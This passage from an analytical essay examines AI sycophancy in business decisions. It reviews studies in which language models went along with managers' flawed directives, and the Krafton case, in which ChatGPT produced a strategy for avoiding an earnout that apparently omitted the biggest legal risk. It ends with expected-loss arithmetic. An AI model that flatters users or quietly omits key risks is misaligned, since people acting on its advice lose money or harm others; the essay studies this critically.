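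Optimism seems quite likely, because language models are too hopeful about shares even when there is nobody to please. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast short-term returns from past ones. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent movements, but the models expected trends to continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. A manager who believed such a forecast would become more hopeful and more certain without being flattered.

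The decimals are ambiguous too. A manager might write $142.37 because of overconfidence, or because ChatGPT supplied that number and the manager copied it.

The finding on accuracy depends on one stock's price over one month. Every forecast was compared with the same final price, so the 300 managers' forecasts weren't independent tests of whether optimism improves accuracy. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the same $5.11 could have made the ChatGPT group more accurate than the others. The version of ChatGPT the managers used also had no live market data, which many chatbots can now look up.

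The experiment also had no group without advice, so we don't know how much forecasts would have changed if managers had simply thought again. It included only managers and executives. If nurses or students had done the same task, their forecasts might also have risen by $5.11, or by twice that. The result shows that business experience doesn't make people immune to a misleading chatbot, but not that power makes them more vulnerable.

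The researchers recommend getting an assessment from the AI and then having a team debate it, but they didn't test this combination. The work by See and colleagues suggests that a manager who arrives at the meeting already more confident in an answer may listen less. It might be better for the team to talk first, or for someone other than the manager to consult the AI.

### Flawed instructions from managers

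The March 2026 tests by Ozturk Birim and colleagues come closer to flattery because they examine what models do when a manager is wrong. The researchers wrote 30 business scenarios, ranging from everyday operations to long-term strategy, and gave them to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test for sycophancy, they gave the models directives based on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions, while others tended to go along with them.

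A company's choice of chatbot may therefore matter a good deal, as it did when models judged the behaviour of people on Reddit. All four models now have newer versions, so their ranking is less useful than the fact that they differed.

The researchers also studied bad advice caused by vague questions. They had the models point out what was unclear in each scenario, and human experts then supplied the missing details. This improved the advice at every level of management, most of all in keeping to limits the manager had set, such as a budget. An executive who asks a vague question may therefore get poor advice even from a model that doesn't flatter.

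The study doesn't show whether models defer to managers more than to other users. Testing that would require giving the models the same flawed proposal from a trainee. Existing tests of whether chatbots agree more with high-status users have mixed results. The study also assessed only the models' replies, not what managers did after reading them.

A directive is also different from an opinion. If a manager says that the market is growing when it is shrinking, a model that agrees is being sycophantic. If the manager tells the model to write a plan to expand, the model could honestly point out that the market is shrinking and still write the plan, but the manager would then have a plan for a bad idea.

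Ozturk Birim and colleagues recommend having a person check the AI's advice for this kind of failure before anyone acts on it.

### The Krafton case

Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, used ChatGPT to try to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. The attempt ended in a trial, which produced unusually detailed evidence of what he asked, what other people told him and what he did next. The judge set out this evidence in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion dated 16 March 2026.

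In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million and agreed to an earnout, an extra payment based on the studio's performance after the sale. Once the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for every further dollar, up to a total of $250 million. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of its operations, including when to release games. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

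The studio planned to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* in August 2025. That spring, Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, which the formula would produce from revenue of about $131 million. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase, thought Krafton had overpaid, and worried that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

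Kim heard several objections before he acted. One founder told him that delaying the game would increase the risk and that it was better to launch early and improve it with players' feedback. A senior Krafton colleague said the current version wasn't in such bad shape, which could become a problem if the dispute went to court. On 2 June the same colleague warned him on Slack that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed the studio's leaders for misconduct, and that it would also risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger attribute this warning to Krafton's legal team in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, but the opinion cites the colleague's message.

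Kim then asked ChatGPT, which replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to the colleague that Krafton had signed "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". Kim later deleted the ChatGPT conversation, so the only surviving account of the answer is his message about it. In the translated message, he wrote that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. This could mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but one translated verb is weak evidence for that.

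At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up an internal task force called Project X to negotiate a deal over the earnout or else take over the studio. He also asked what to do if no deal was possible, and ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which he shared with Krafton's head of strategy. Over the next month Krafton followed most of its recommendations.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
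|---|---|
| Keep telling people that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message on the studio's websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the new game, and falsely claimed they were considering it |
| Take control of publishing rights and access to the game's code | Locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the main online shop for its games |
| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of one founder's work on films |

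When negotiations stalled in late June, the head of strategy told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders, saying the three intended to release the game too early.

The studio's former shareholders sued and won. By the time of the trial, Krafton had dropped its original reason for the dismissals and argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they were working and that all three leaders had downloaded company files. The judge found that Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles. She called the downloads wrong but accepted that the three had made them to protect the studio's work, not to deceive anyone. She gave Gill back control of the studio and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of time he had been out of his job. That moved the basic deadline from the end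 of 2025 to mid-September 2026. She left damages for a second stage.

The second stage never happened. *Subnautica 2* went on sale in May 2026 and sold five million copies in 22 days (문, 2026, *크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*). On 1 July Krafton announced a settlement without disclosing its terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill gave some details, saying that everyone at the studio would receive a bonus in three annual instalments and that staff would get "significantly more" than under the original terms, according to PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out*. The magazine adds that the bill could equal about a third of Krafton's 2025 profit.

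Gill left the studio as part of the deal. The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) says in its headline that the "CEO who used ChatGPT to dodge them" was stepping down, but that CEO was Kim, who was still running Krafton at the end of July.

### Did ChatGPT flatter Kim?

The surviving evidence contains no praise, and the one factual answer we know about wasn't sycophantic. ChatGPT gave Kim an unwelcome answer, roughly the same as his colleague's, and both turned out to be right.

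ChatGPT's next response looks more like compliance, since a model can write a plan without endorsing it. Kim wanted to avoid paying, and when he stopped asking whether he could and started asking how, ChatGPT helped. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* reports that the chatbot called the earnout difficult to cancel but "nevertheless provided a strategy to do so as requested".

It could still be called sycophancy if, as Cheng and colleagues argue, unquestioning advice is an implicit endorsement. The summary of the strategy quoted in the opinion includes suggestions to prepare memos on how to interpret the contract and to consult outsiders, but no warning that locking the studio out might itself break the contract. The rest of the document may have contained one. If it didn't, Kim received a confident, well-organized plan that omitted the worst risk, much as he might have from a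 nervous subordinate.

To test which explanation fits better, someone could give a chatbot the contract twice, once posing as Krafton's chief executive and once as the studio's, and ask who would win in court. A sycophantic chatbot would tell each executive that they had the stronger case, while a merely compliant one would give both the same answer and then help each to plan.

It is also unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. Kim was considering dismissals before he consulted it, he had a large financial reason to delay the game, and a colleague finally suggested going ahead with the takeover. ChatGPT seems to have contributed the task force and many of the tactics. A consultant could have supplied something similar, though more slowly, and a lawyer might have refused. According to the opinion, Kim had involved his legal team by the end of May, and the team later drafted the letter of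 demands, although Thomson Reuters says he bypassed it.

In one respect, Kim resembles the flattered executives in the 2011 study. He got bad news from people he worked with, and even from the chatbot, but carried on anyway. His case is therefore a poor example of isolation, but a better one of how power lets someone carry out a bad plan. Many people ask chatbots how to get out of agreements they regret, but few can shut the other side out of its own business the same week.

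### What a mistake costs

Expected loss is a simple way to compare the cost of bad AI advice to a household and to a firm. For one decision, it is the chance that the chatbot misleads the user, times the chance that nobody corrects the mistake, times the amount at stake.

Suppose a family is deciding whether to put $10,000 into a cousin's restaurant, and a company is deciding whether to put $10 million into a new product. Both investments would lose all the money. Assume first that power makes no difference to how easily people are misled, so each investment has a 5% chance of going ahead because of a chatbot's flattery. A friend or relative talks the family out of it 20% of the time, while the company's lawyers, finance staff or board stop the product 80% of the time.

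The family's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $400. The company's is 0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $100,000. All these numbers are invented. The table shows what happens when some of them change while the family's expected loss stays at $400.

| Assumption about the company | Company's expected loss | Compared with the family's |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $100,000 | 250 times as large |
| Executives are half as easy to mislead | $50,000 | 125 times |
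| Executives are twice as easy to mislead | $200,000 | 500 times |
| Staff and board are yes-men and stop only 20% of mistakes | $400,000 | 1,000 times |
| Checks stop 99% of mistakes | $5,000 | 12.5 times |
| Checks stop 99.95% of mistakes | $250 | Smaller |

The company almost always loses more dollars per decision because it has a thousand times as much at stake. Whether power makes people easier to mislead hardly affects this comparison. Even if executives were ten times harder to mislead than other people, the company's expected loss would be 25 times the family's. The two losses would be equal only if the company's checks stopped all but about one mistake in 1,250.

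Real checks fall well short of that, and some work late. Courts corrected Krafton's mistake only after Gill had been out of his job for more than eight months. Suppose the company's staff stop half of all mistakes before any money is spent, the board stops another 30% after half the money has gone, and nobody stops the remaining 20%. The expected loss is then 0.05 × (0.3 × $5 million + 0.2 × $10 million), or $175,000, even though the company eventually stops 80% of its mistakes.

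Flattery may also weaken the checks. The calculation treats the chance of being misled and the chance of being corrected as independent, but an executive made more confident by a chatbot may overrule the lawyer who would otherwise have stopped the plan. Kim's colleague gave him an accurate warning but had no power to make him follow it, whereas a board can stop a chief executive if it finds out in time.

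Chat records can help here, though usually afterwards. Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT became evidence because they lacked the legal privilege that protects advice from a lawyer. Executives who know a judge might read their questions may ask more careful ones, or they may delete the answers, as Kim did.

### When the answer reverses

The calculation includes the times a chatbot misleads somebody but not the times it prevents a mistake, and including both could reverse the comparison. Suppose the chatbot talks 5% of users into a bad decision and 6% out of one. The expected gain is then $80 for the family and $20,000 for the company, because higher stakes multiply the benefits of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made smaller errors after using an ordinary chatbot than after using none, so powerful users could gain the most. That depends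 on whether strategic decisions resemble the tasks in the experiment, where the chatbot had the full details of the problem, and on whether the executive is still open to changing the plan.

Flattery could also cost ordinary users more in total than it costs companies, even though each executive's mistake is far more expensive. In the first row of the table, the company's expected loss equals the combined expected loss of 250 families. The United States has more than 100 million households. If each made one such decision a year with a chatbot's help, American companies would have to make more than 400,000 comparable $10 million decisions a year to lose as much.

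Dollars are also an imperfect measure of harm. If the family has $50,000 in savings, it could lose a fifth of that. The company's $10 million loss might be spread across 10,000 shareholders who lose $1,000 each, which is only 0.2% of their wealth if each has $500,000.

Suppose we measure harm by adding up the share of wealth that each person loses. The family's loss counts as 0.2 and the shareholders' losses as 10,000 × 0.002, or 20. After allowing for the chance of each mistake, the expected harm from the company's decision is 25 times the family's, not 250 times. The two would be equal only if the shareholders had $12.5 million each. If the company also had to lay people off, the harm would be greater, because losing a job costs most people far more than 0.2% of what they own.

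The family's expected loss is still much larger than any one shareholder's, though, at $400 compared with $10. The executive who consulted the chatbot may lose nothing. Executives have plenty of people to check the answer with, which someone asking about their own savings may not, but they have less reason to check because they are mostly risking other people's money. Kim's bonus or reputation may have suffered, but four weeks after the settlement he was presenting Krafton's results to investors, including the highest half-year revenue in its history.
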